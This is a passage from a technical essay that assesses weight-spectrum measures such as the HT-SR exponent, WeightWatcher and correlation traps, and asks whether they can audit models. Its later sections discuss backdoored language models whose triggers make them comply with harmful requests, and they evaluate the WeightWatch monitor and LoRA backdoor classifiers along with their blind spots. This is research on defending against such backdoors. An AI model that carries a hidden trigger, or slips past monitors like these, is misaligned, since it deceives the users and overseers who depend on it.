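Finished models also seem to need little rescaling. Kim computed the factors that would balance the paired attention matrices in eight public models, and they ranged from 0.837 to 1.077. Factors of that size change eigenvalues by at most about 30%, compared with a factor of 100 in the two-unit example. An experiment in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) suggests that training can also undo some effects of rescaling. When the researchers rescaled a network, the loss became much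 sharper, but the sharpness fell quickly as SGD continued. However, they measured sharpness, and the eigenvalues may not have recovered with it.

The reply therefore applies to most weights as they come out of training, but not necessarily as a user receives them. Kim notes that some compression tools shift scale from one weight matrix to another so that the weights can be stored at lower precision. This rescaling preserves the function the network computes but can change α.

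Kim studied how rescaling affects gradients. In one test, two differently scaled versions of a language model that classifies movie reviews made identical predictions. Kim removed 22 attention heads from each version, choosing them by the size of their gradients. The two sets of removed heads differed by four, and the pruned models scored 50.92% and 94.84%. The same test would work for pruning methods based on α.

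Kim proposes balancing the paired matrices before measuring them, or using a measure that rescaling doesn't affect. Either approach would also work for spectra. For attention, one could compute the eigenvalues of the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ, which doesn't depend on G. For ReLU layers, one could first rescale every unit so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length.

### Learning from a random teacher

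A network can also learn perfectly and still have weights that look random. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that learns from a teacher with random weights. If the student has the same architecture and copies the teacher exactly, its weight matrices are also random and pass every test the teacher's would. In Weaver's terms, they look like disorganized complexity, although every entry has the value the task requires.

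Subtracting the initial weights would not help here, though it did show what the lazy network had learned. If the student started from its own random weights, subtracting them from its final weights would give the difference between two independent random matrices, which is another random matrix with twice the variance.

The example is an imperfect case of hidden organization. The student's weights depend on the teacher's but not on one another, so the student arguably has no organization if the term means dependence among a network's own weights. But the student has learned everything there was to learn, so a random-looking spectrum cannot rule out learning.

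Results from random teachers may not apply to networks trained on photographs and text. Thamm and colleagues argue that image classifiers learn rules that fit into a few directions, which stand out against the random part of a layer's weights. They leave open whether this holds for other tasks.

### Language models with fixed spectra

Natural data do not force a spectrum to change, however. Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, trained language models with a method called POET. It starts with a random matrix W₀, leaves it fixed and learns two orthogonal matrices, R and P, which act as rotations or reflections. The layer's weights are then

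W = R·W₀·P.

Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change singular values, so the trained layer has the same spectrum as the random matrix, apart from small approximation errors. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way on web text reached a perplexity of 13.70, compared with 14.73 for the same architecture trained with AdamW. An untrained language model's perplexity is roughly its vocabulary size, usually tens of thousands.

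In *Pion*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the rotations directly to the weights at every training step. Their model of the same size reached a loss of 2.7350 on new text, close to Muon's 2.7225 and well below AdamW's. It averaged 47.69 across eight benchmarks, slightly above the Muon model's 46.34.

In these models, any test that uses only a layer's eigenvalues gives nearly the same result before and after training. A test of the singular vectors might detect a difference. Qiu and colleagues argue that a rotated Gaussian matrix has the same distribution as the original, which would make that test fail too. But this holds only if the rotations are independent of the matrix, and training fits the rotations to the matrix.

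The POET experiments also show that the choice of spectrum matters. The team trained a 60-million-parameter model from four kinds of starting matrix, including one with every singular value set to 1.

| Training method | Spectrum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | free to change | 26.68 |
| POET, standard Gaussian | fixed, random | 26.22 |
| POET, Glorot | fixed, random | 25.79 |
| POET, normalized Gaussian | fixed, random | 25.37 |
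| POET, all singular values equal | fixed, flat | 27.29 |

The flat spectrum gave the worst result, although flat spectra score best under the free-energy theory. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the theory covers the last layer of a network that fits its data exactly. The standard and Glorot matrices differ only in the size of their entries, so size alone accounts for the 0.43 difference between their results.

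The flat spectrum is at least as much of a problem for HT-SR. When all the eigenvalues are equal, their logarithmic distances from the start of the tail are zero, and the formula for α divides by zero. The exponent is effectively infinite, so every such layer would count as untrained under HT-SR. Yet the model's perplexity was only 0.61 higher than that of the AdamW model.

Defenders can fairly say that most published models were trained with optimizers that do change spectra. But someone who doesn't know how a particular model was trained cannot assume that learning would have changed its eigenvalues.

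### Detection works in one direction

A departure from the random baseline can be good evidence of organization once a researcher has ruled out other explanations. A spectrum that matches the baseline is much weaker evidence that a layer lacks organization, because the layer may have learned patterns below the detection threshold, or training may have changed only its singular vectors. After long training with AdamW, a random-looking spectrum is some evidence that the layer learned little, but this inference requires knowing the optimizer.

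Quantifying organization is harder, because equal values of the exponent α would have to mean equal amounts of organization. α describes how steeply the tail falls, not how much of the spectrum is in it. A layer with 50 eigenvalues in its tail can have the same α as a layer with 500, although the second has ten times as many unusual directions.

Shi and colleagues used Pion to train Qwen3-1.7B, an existing language model, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 16.87 to 36.12, while Pion held the singular values of the matrices it trained nearly constant. The α of those matrices should therefore be almost the same before and after training. Training with AdamW instead raised the score to 34.82. Shi and colleagues cite earlier findings that this kind of training largely preserves spectra even with ordinary optimizers.

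One could use α only to rank models, which is less demanding, but the evidence is mixed on whether rankings survive a change of optimizer. In *HTMuon*, small language models trained with Muon had a higher average α and a higher perplexity than models trained with COSMOS, a variant of Muon, as HT-SR predicts. But *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that the benefit of flatter spectra depends on the task. The paper measures stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one and is higher for a flatter spectrum. Muon preserved stable rank and gave a lower loss than AdamW in a small language model, but the ranking of the optimizers reversed in a small vision transformer.

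Researchers could try to calibrate α by training networks on artificial tasks with a known number of relevant directions, using several optimizers, and checking whether α changes with that number in the same way with each optimizer. Without such a calibration, researchers can at most use α to rank models, and they have reason to trust the ranking only among models with similar training.

HT-SR does not attempt interpretation, and eigenvalues alone could not support it, since they don't distinguish even copying from swapping.

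### Power laws rarely identify a mechanism

Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter criticized claims about power laws more generally in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (*Science*, 2012). They argued that many reported power laws have little statistical support, and that even a good fit is not evidence of a universal law without a theory of the process behind it. Different processes can produce similar tails. They thought that knowing a distribution has a heavy tail usually matters more than knowing whether a power law fits it.

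By one rule of thumb, a credible power law should hold over at least two orders of magnitude. Weight spectra can rarely meet this standard. In an ideal tail of n eigenvalues, the largest is typically about n^(1/(α−1)) times the smallest, so a tail that spans a factor of 100 needs about 100^(α−1) eigenvalues.

| Tail exponent α | Eigenvalues needed to span a factor of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
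| 4 | 1,000,000 |

AlexNet's largest fully connected layers have 4,096 eigenvalues. A layer of that size can meet the standard if α is close to 2, but not if α is 3 or 4, even if every eigenvalue belongs to the tail. Many of the exponents Martin and Mahoney reported therefore come from tails too short to reliably distinguish a power law from other curves.

The fitted exponent α can still serve as a descriptive index, but these limits weaken any inference from it to how the network learned.

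### What a measure gains from data

When data are available, the local learning coefficient can measure how tightly they constrain a network's weights. Lau and colleagues developed it from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory. The weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the trained loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^ℓ, where the exponent ℓ is the coefficient.

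If a model has one weight w and loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The interval's length is proportional to ε^(1/2), so ℓ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval is much wider for small ε, and ℓ = 1/4. A lower coefficient means more settings work almost equally well, so the network's solution is simpler in this sense.

Rescaling does not change the coefficient ℓ. Suppose a ReLU unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and the loss is (ab − 1)². Near a = b = 1, the settings with loss below ε form a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so ℓ = 1/2. Near a = 10 and b = 0.1, the width is different but still proportional to √ε, so ℓ is still 1/2. The eigenvalue of the incoming weight, a², is 1 at the first point and 100 at the second.

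The data connect the weights to what the network does. The classifier with reordered outputs would be easy to detect immediately, because its loss on the data would be high. The data can also be used to study a student of a random teacher, or a model trained with Pion, whose eigenvalues look untrained. Wilson and colleagues mention that the local learning coefficient seems to correlate with model quality, but stress that it depends on training data.

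Estimating the coefficient also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to sample many nearby settings of the weights and compute the loss for each. With suitable test data, they can measure a model's accuracy directly using much less compute. The coefficient is useful for measuring how complex a solution the network has found, but as a single number, it doesn't identify which features or computations make up that solution.

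## Using weight spectra to audit models

An auditor who has a model's weights but no data might ask whether a layer is undertrained, whether the model is overfitted, whether someone has altered it, and whether it hides unwanted behaviour. A complete account of how the model works could answer all four questions, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such accounts have proven difficult. This is one reason for interest in coarser measures such as weight spectra.

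### Undertrained layers

Users of HT-SR treat a layer with an α above about 6 as undertrained. The strongest evidence for this rule is the comparison of GPT with GPT2-small, in which the weaker model had many such layers. But Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, describe the upper limit as loose, partly because it can depend on a matrix's shape. They also acknowledge that some very well-trained models have layers with a much larger α, for reasons nobody fully understands.

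A warning can also correctly identify an untrained layer that does not harm the model. When Mason-Williams and colleagues reset a layer to its initial weights, many of their digit classifiers worked just as well as before. A large α is therefore most useful for choosing which layers to examine further, preferably by comparing layers of the same shape in a model whose optimizer is known. The auditor still needs data to find out whether a suspicious layer harms the model.

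### Networks that learn late and then get worse

Some networks fit their training examples perfectly, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then improve sharply. Researchers call this grokking. In the workshop paper *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) kept training such a network far beyond that point and found that the improvement did not last. Their 2026 paper extends the work and adds a second network.

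The first network had three layers, with 200 ReLU units in each of the two hidden layers. Prakash and Martin trained it to classify handwritten digits using 1,000 MNIST images, 100 of each digit, and tested it on the standard 10,000 test images. They multiplied the usual initial weights by 8 and trained with AdamW for 10 million steps of 200 images each, or two million passes through the training set. The main experiment used no weight decay.

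Training accuracy reached 100% somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy then rose, peaked at about a million steps, and fell to about 50% by the end, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Prakash and Martin call this late decline anti-grokking. The 2026 abstract describes it as a return to chance, but guessing among ten digits would score only 10%.

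| Stage | Steps | α, first layer | α, second layer | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalizing | 100,000 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Peak test accuracy | 1 million | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| After the collapse | 10 million | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The average α falls at every stage, and after the collapse both layers have α below 2, the region that SETOL associates with overfitting. In this network, α distinguished a model that had not yet generalized from one that had stopped generalizing without using any data, even though both models had perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy.

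The first layer's matrix is 784 by 200 and the second's is square, so part of the difference between their exponents may come from their shapes. An α of 0.9 is odd because the maximum-likelihood formula for an unbounded tail always gives a value above 1. The program must have fitted something else, such as a power law with an upper limit.

### Correlation traps

The 2026 paper relies mainly on a different signal, the number of correlation traps. WeightWatcher finds these by running the shuffle test on each layer and counting the eigenvalues that still lie further above the random edge than chance would explain.

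In the digit network, neither hidden layer had any traps before the collapse. Afterwards, the first layer had 7.5 on average (standard deviation 5.6) and the second had one. The 2025 paper's table lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, which contradicts the paper's text, but the 2026 table lists none.

The name is misleading, because whatever survives shuffling comes from the values of the entries, not from correlations between columns. A few very large weights are one possible cause, and Prakash and Martin give a short proof that a single one is enough. If a column of N entries contains an entry of size a, the column's mean square is at least a²/N, and the largest eigenvalue of X is at least the mean square of any column. Shuffling can move the entry to another column but doesn't change its size, so the bound still holds. In the 4,000 by 1,000 example, this argument guarantees a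 trap only if the entry exceeds about 95 standard deviations, roughly twice the size that the detection threshold requires.

The other possibility is a shift in the average weight. Adding a constant m to every entry adds a rank-one pattern that shuffling doesn't change. In the example, where the entries have variance 1, the pattern has strength θ² = 1,000·m², so it passes the threshold of 0.5 once m exceeds about 0.022. A shift of 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, produces an eigenvalue of about 11.3, well above the edge at 2.25. Such a shift would be hard to see in a histogram of the weights but obvious from their average.

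Prakash and Martin found extreme entries after the collapse, including weights of about −14.8 and 5.7 in the first layer, well outside the earlier range. They argue that traps make a layer's weights statistically atypical, like a sample whose mean does not represent the population, and that an atypical layer will generalize badly. This is more an analogy than an argument, because shifting every weight in a layer by m adds m times the sum of the inputs to every unit, and later layers might use or cancel that signal.

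The first layer's leading singular vector provides more direct evidence. It has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. The image looked like noise before generalization, a smooth ring at the peak, and an 8 after the collapse. By then, many of the layer's rows also looked like digits. Prakash and Martin conclude that the network had memorized particular training images, and that certain traps correspond to them.

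The pictures make memorization plausible, but the link to traps is weaker. Shuffling scatters the pixels, which destroys the digit shape and preserves only the unusual sizes of the weights that draw it. A good test would be to shrink the extreme weights and see whether test accuracy recovers, which neither grokking paper reports doing. A simpler measure of the weight values might work as well as the trap count, since the shuffled spectrum depends only on those values and their random order, and so contains no further information about training.

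### The same signals in a transformer

The second network was a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Prakash and Martin again kept training the network long after it had learned the task, and measured α and traps in eight weight matrices.

| Stage | Test accuracy | Average α | Lowest and highest α | Traps per matrix |
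|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalizing | 40% | 4.10 | 2.81, 5.22 | 0 |
| Peak test accuracy | 97% | 2.02 | 1.56, 2.86 | 0 |
| After the collapse | 68% | 3.89 | 3.17, 5.03 | 4.9 |

The trap count behaved as it had in the digit network, but α moved in the opposite direction during the collapse. According to the 2025 abstract, an α below 2 "invariably" precedes anti-grokking. In the transformer, four of the eight matrices were below 2 at peak accuracy, and none was below 3 after the collapse. An auditor who applied the rule would have flagged the model at peak accuracy and passed it after the collapse. The average α before generalization was also too close to the average after the collapse to tell the two stages apart, since α varied by 0.7 or more between matrices at both.

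The undertraining rule would have failed as well. No matrix had an α above 6 before the transformer generalized.

Prakash and Martin explain that the transformer's spectra followed a power law over almost their whole range, which makes a separate fit to the tail unreliable, and that traps distort the fit further. They describe the late decline as forgetting, unlike the memorization in the digit network. These explanations may be right, but an auditor would need to know which kind of failure to expect before deciding whether a high or a low α was a bad sign.

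The claim that α is about 2 at peak accuracy also has mixed support. The transformer's average was 2.02, but the digit network's was 2.9. A second digit network, with initial weights multiplied by 4 instead of 8, averaged 2.68 at peak accuracy. As its test accuracy then dropped from 89% to 62%, α fell to 1.36 and traps appeared, so the pattern from the first experiment appeared again with a different initialization. The overall size of the weights, nearly constant until then, also rose from 16.8 to 27.6.

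Prakash and Martin compared their signals with four published measures of grokking, including the size of the weights, and found that none of the four identified the collapse unambiguously. The 2025 paper presented α as the measure that distinguishes all three stages, but the 2026 version treats it as secondary to traps.

The 2025 paper called α an early warning of the collapse, but in the November 2026 paper on the renormalization group, Martin describes α's fall below 2 as late. It happens after the first trap appears and after test accuracy has started to drop. Traps appear at about the same time as the drop in accuracy. Either signal might confirm a collapse, but both gave little warning.

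A control experiment suggests that counting traps could produce false alarms. With a weight decay of 0.01, the digit network's test accuracy slipped slightly and then stayed near its peak. The network still ended with two traps in its first layer and one in its second, and the network that collapsed also had one in its second layer. The collapsed network had more traps in total, so a high count might still indicate a serious problem, but there are too few experiments to set a threshold.

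Networks often solve this kind of addition by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and the transformer lost much of this structure in the collapse. In the table that represents the input numbers, six frequencies carried 28% of the variation before generalization, about 89% at peak accuracy, and 12% after the collapse. This measure also uses only the weights, and it separates the three stages clearly, but Prakash and Martin could compute it only because they knew the task and the kind of solution to look for.

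The experiments are good evidence that long training can damage a small network in a way that leaves extreme weights behind, but weak evidence about overfitting in general. Networks in Meng and Yao's experiments overfitted within 248 passes through their data, and nobody has checked those networks for traps. An auditor who finds no traps in a model cannot conclude that it generalizes well.

### Scans of released models

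Prakash and Martin also ran WeightWatcher on GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They report an unusually large number of layers with an α below 2 and mention traps without giving the counts. They suggest that these anomalies may harm the models' performance in unpredictable ways.

They did not test that suggestion against the models' behaviour, for example by predicting which of several models would do worst on newly written questions, or by checking whether changing the flagged layers improves the answers. A low α does not necessarily indicate damage, since half of the matrices in their own transformer had an α below 2 when it was 97% accurate. In the scan, GPT-OSS differs from the models used to set HT-SR's warning bands, but its design or training method could explain the difference as easily as overfitting.

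Martin shows the GPT-OSS exponents again, alongside a scan of the Qwen2.5 instruct models, which Alibaba made by fine-tuning base models to follow instructions. For Qwen2.5, Martin subtracted the base weights from the instruct weights and fitted α to the difference. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because it removes what the two models share. But the warning bands come from complete weight matrices, and applying them to a difference assumes that they hold there too. Martin calls the bands heuristic and offers the scans as examples, without relating the exponents to any test of what the models do.

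### Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has a trusted copy of the original model can detect an alteration by comparing the files. Finding out what the alteration does is harder. The singular vectors of the difference between the two models' weights are more useful for this than its eigenvalues.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose fine-tuning repeatedly trains a layer on one input v. The gradient for the layer's weights is always gvᵀ, where g depends on the desired change in the output. After several steps with learning rate η, the total change is

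ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + …)vᵀ,

which has rank one. Its right singular vector is the input direction, and its left singular vector is the direction in which the output has moved. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, but a response that it teaches over and over could still leave a strong direction in ΔW.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built a monitor, WeightWatch, on this idea. It is separate from WeightWatcher. For each layer of a language model, they compute the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights in two matrices and keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its internal activity aligns with each vector. The monitor flags any later conversation in which the alignment falls outside the recorded range.

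The method's chance of a false alarm is easy to bound. If n conversations come from the same source, the last is equally likely to hold any rank along a given direction, so it has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. This guarantee fails if users start asking about different things.

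Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular word or phrase triggers. The trigger made these models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Small add-on to the weights, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Small add-on, several alternative triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
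| Fine-tuning of all weights, three trigger types | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.8% | 0.70% |

They attribute the weak result in the second row to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained that model with rarer triggers, the share flagged rose only from 67% to 70%, so word frequency is probably not the whole explanation.

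They also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget a topic or suppress harmful knowledge. The monitor flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of conversations about the removed material, and at most 1.8% of ordinary ones.

These results are much better than any tail exponent has achieved, but besides the suspect model's weights, the method needs sample conversations and, in most cases, the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it directly to the weights of the five models with poisoned feedback, it caught every triggered conversation in two models, fewer than half in two others, and 7% in the last. The false-alarm rate was about 10% for each model, so the last result was no better than chance.

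The monitor also works only while the model is running, so it can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. If no conversation in the auditor's sample contains the trigger, the monitor won't reveal the backdoor.

An auditor can use the same vectors to form hypotheses about what fine-tuning emphasized. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had another language model summarize the ones that scored highest and lowest along each vector. The Qwen summaries mentioned emoji far more often than the others. The researchers then gave each model 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

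This study tested a prediction from the weights against the model's behaviour, unlike Martin's scan of the Qwen2.5 differences. But the method can miss a topic altogether. About 2–4% of a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning data concerned politics, but none of the direction summaries did. The paper suggests that training on a topic does not always change behaviour. The lack of a direction for a topic is therefore poor evidence that the topic was missing from the training data.

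### Finding backdoors from weights alone

Other researchers have tried to detect backdoors without running the model. They study LoRA adapters, small files that change a language model's behaviour by adding a matrix ΔW = BA to some of its weight matrices, where B and A are thin matrices. Quick screening would be useful because anyone can upload an adapter to a public repository. An adapter also stores its changes separately from the original weights, so researchers can examine them without subtracting the base model's weights.

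A LoRA update ΔW typically has rank 16, which gives it at most 16 nonzero singular values, too few to fit a useful tail exponent. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) instead computes five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the overall size of the matrix, how evenly the singular values are spread, and whether the entries include extreme values. A simple classifier combines the 20 numbers.

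For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), the team used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to fit the classifier and choose its threshold. The classifier then made no errors on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones. The new poisoned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as the earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect unfamiliar attacks.

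The classifier must also be refitted for each model family, because the informative statistics differ. The researchers scored each statistic by how often it ranks a poisoned adapter and a clean one in the expected order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Extreme entries worked best for Llama, at 0.98. The best statistics for the other two families scored lower: the largest singular value's share reached only about 0.83 for Qwen, and the evenness of the singular values only about 0.82 for Gemma.

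*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a different signal in a test set of 30 poisoned and four clean adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The size of the weight change varied more from matrix to matrix in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. Measures of how concentrated the change was in a few directions scored only 0.52 to 0.64, close to chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse ranking, with overall size the weakest of five statistics and concentration among the better ones.

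The studies used different tasks, matrices and attacks, so both results could be right. If both are right, neither signal is a general mark of a backdoor. In the second study, the highest clean score (1.052 × 10⁻⁴) was also only slightly below the lowest poisoned score (1.062 × 10⁻⁴), and the threshold was chosen using the same adapters. According to the paper, clean adapters trained with other settings might score higher.

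Another experiment in that paper shows why the size of a change is a poor guide to its function. The researchers ran a poisoned model on inputs containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those from a clean model. Without replacements, the attack worked 73% of the time.

| Type of matrix | Average growth in poisoned adapters | Lowest attack success after replacement |
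|---|---|---|
| MLP gate projection | 2.9% | 10% |
| MLP down projection | 1.9% | 3% |
| Attention value projection | 0.4% | 47% |

The gate projection had changed most, but replacing the down projection's output disrupted the attack more than replacing the gate projection's. The experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

Singular vectors can sometimes reveal the content of a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their poisoned adapters to output a fixed word, then looked for that word among the 20 vocabulary items that best matched the leading singular vector of one matrix. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list, though the classifier still detected these attacks.

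### What an audit would need

An auditor needs to know how often a test flags harmless models. A test that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of almost 6%. If one adapter in 1,000 on a public site were poisoned, a 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for every backdoor found. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 clean adapters, as varied as the ones people upload, without a single false alarm. Prakash and Martin give no false-alarm rate for α or trap counts.

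The tests would also have to work on much larger models. The adapter studies used base models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the general-purpose models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined had 7 or 8 billion. GPT-OSS 120B is far larger, but its scan did not include a behavioural test. The strongest models are not open-weight, so only their developers, or auditors they give access to, could examine the weights.

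Research has also not established a link between weight spectra and safety. HT-SR researchers have compared α with accuracy, loss and similar scores, none of which measures honesty. A model trained thoroughly to mislead people could have the same exponents as one trained thoroughly to inform them. The backdoor detectors do look directly for a safety problem, but only for a planted response to a trigger. Their success is not evidence that they can detect unwanted behaviour that arises during ordinary training.

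An audit also has to be reliable when the developer wants to pass it, and no one has shown that any of these methods would be.

Even an honest developer's tools can rescale weights without changing what a model does, so an audit that uses α should first put the weights into a standard form. Auditors should also choose the measure, the threshold, and whether high or low values count as bad before anyone sees the model's test results. This matters because α below 2 and α near 4 both accompanied a collapse in the grokking experiments.

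The evidence for α comes from people with an interest in it. Charles Martin wrote WeightWatcher, co-wrote both grokking papers, and runs Calculation Consulting, a consultancy that could benefit if companies come to trust the tool. This does not make the results wrong. Because WeightWatcher is open source, an independent group could test it on models whose faults are known only to someone else, then compare its warnings with those faults.
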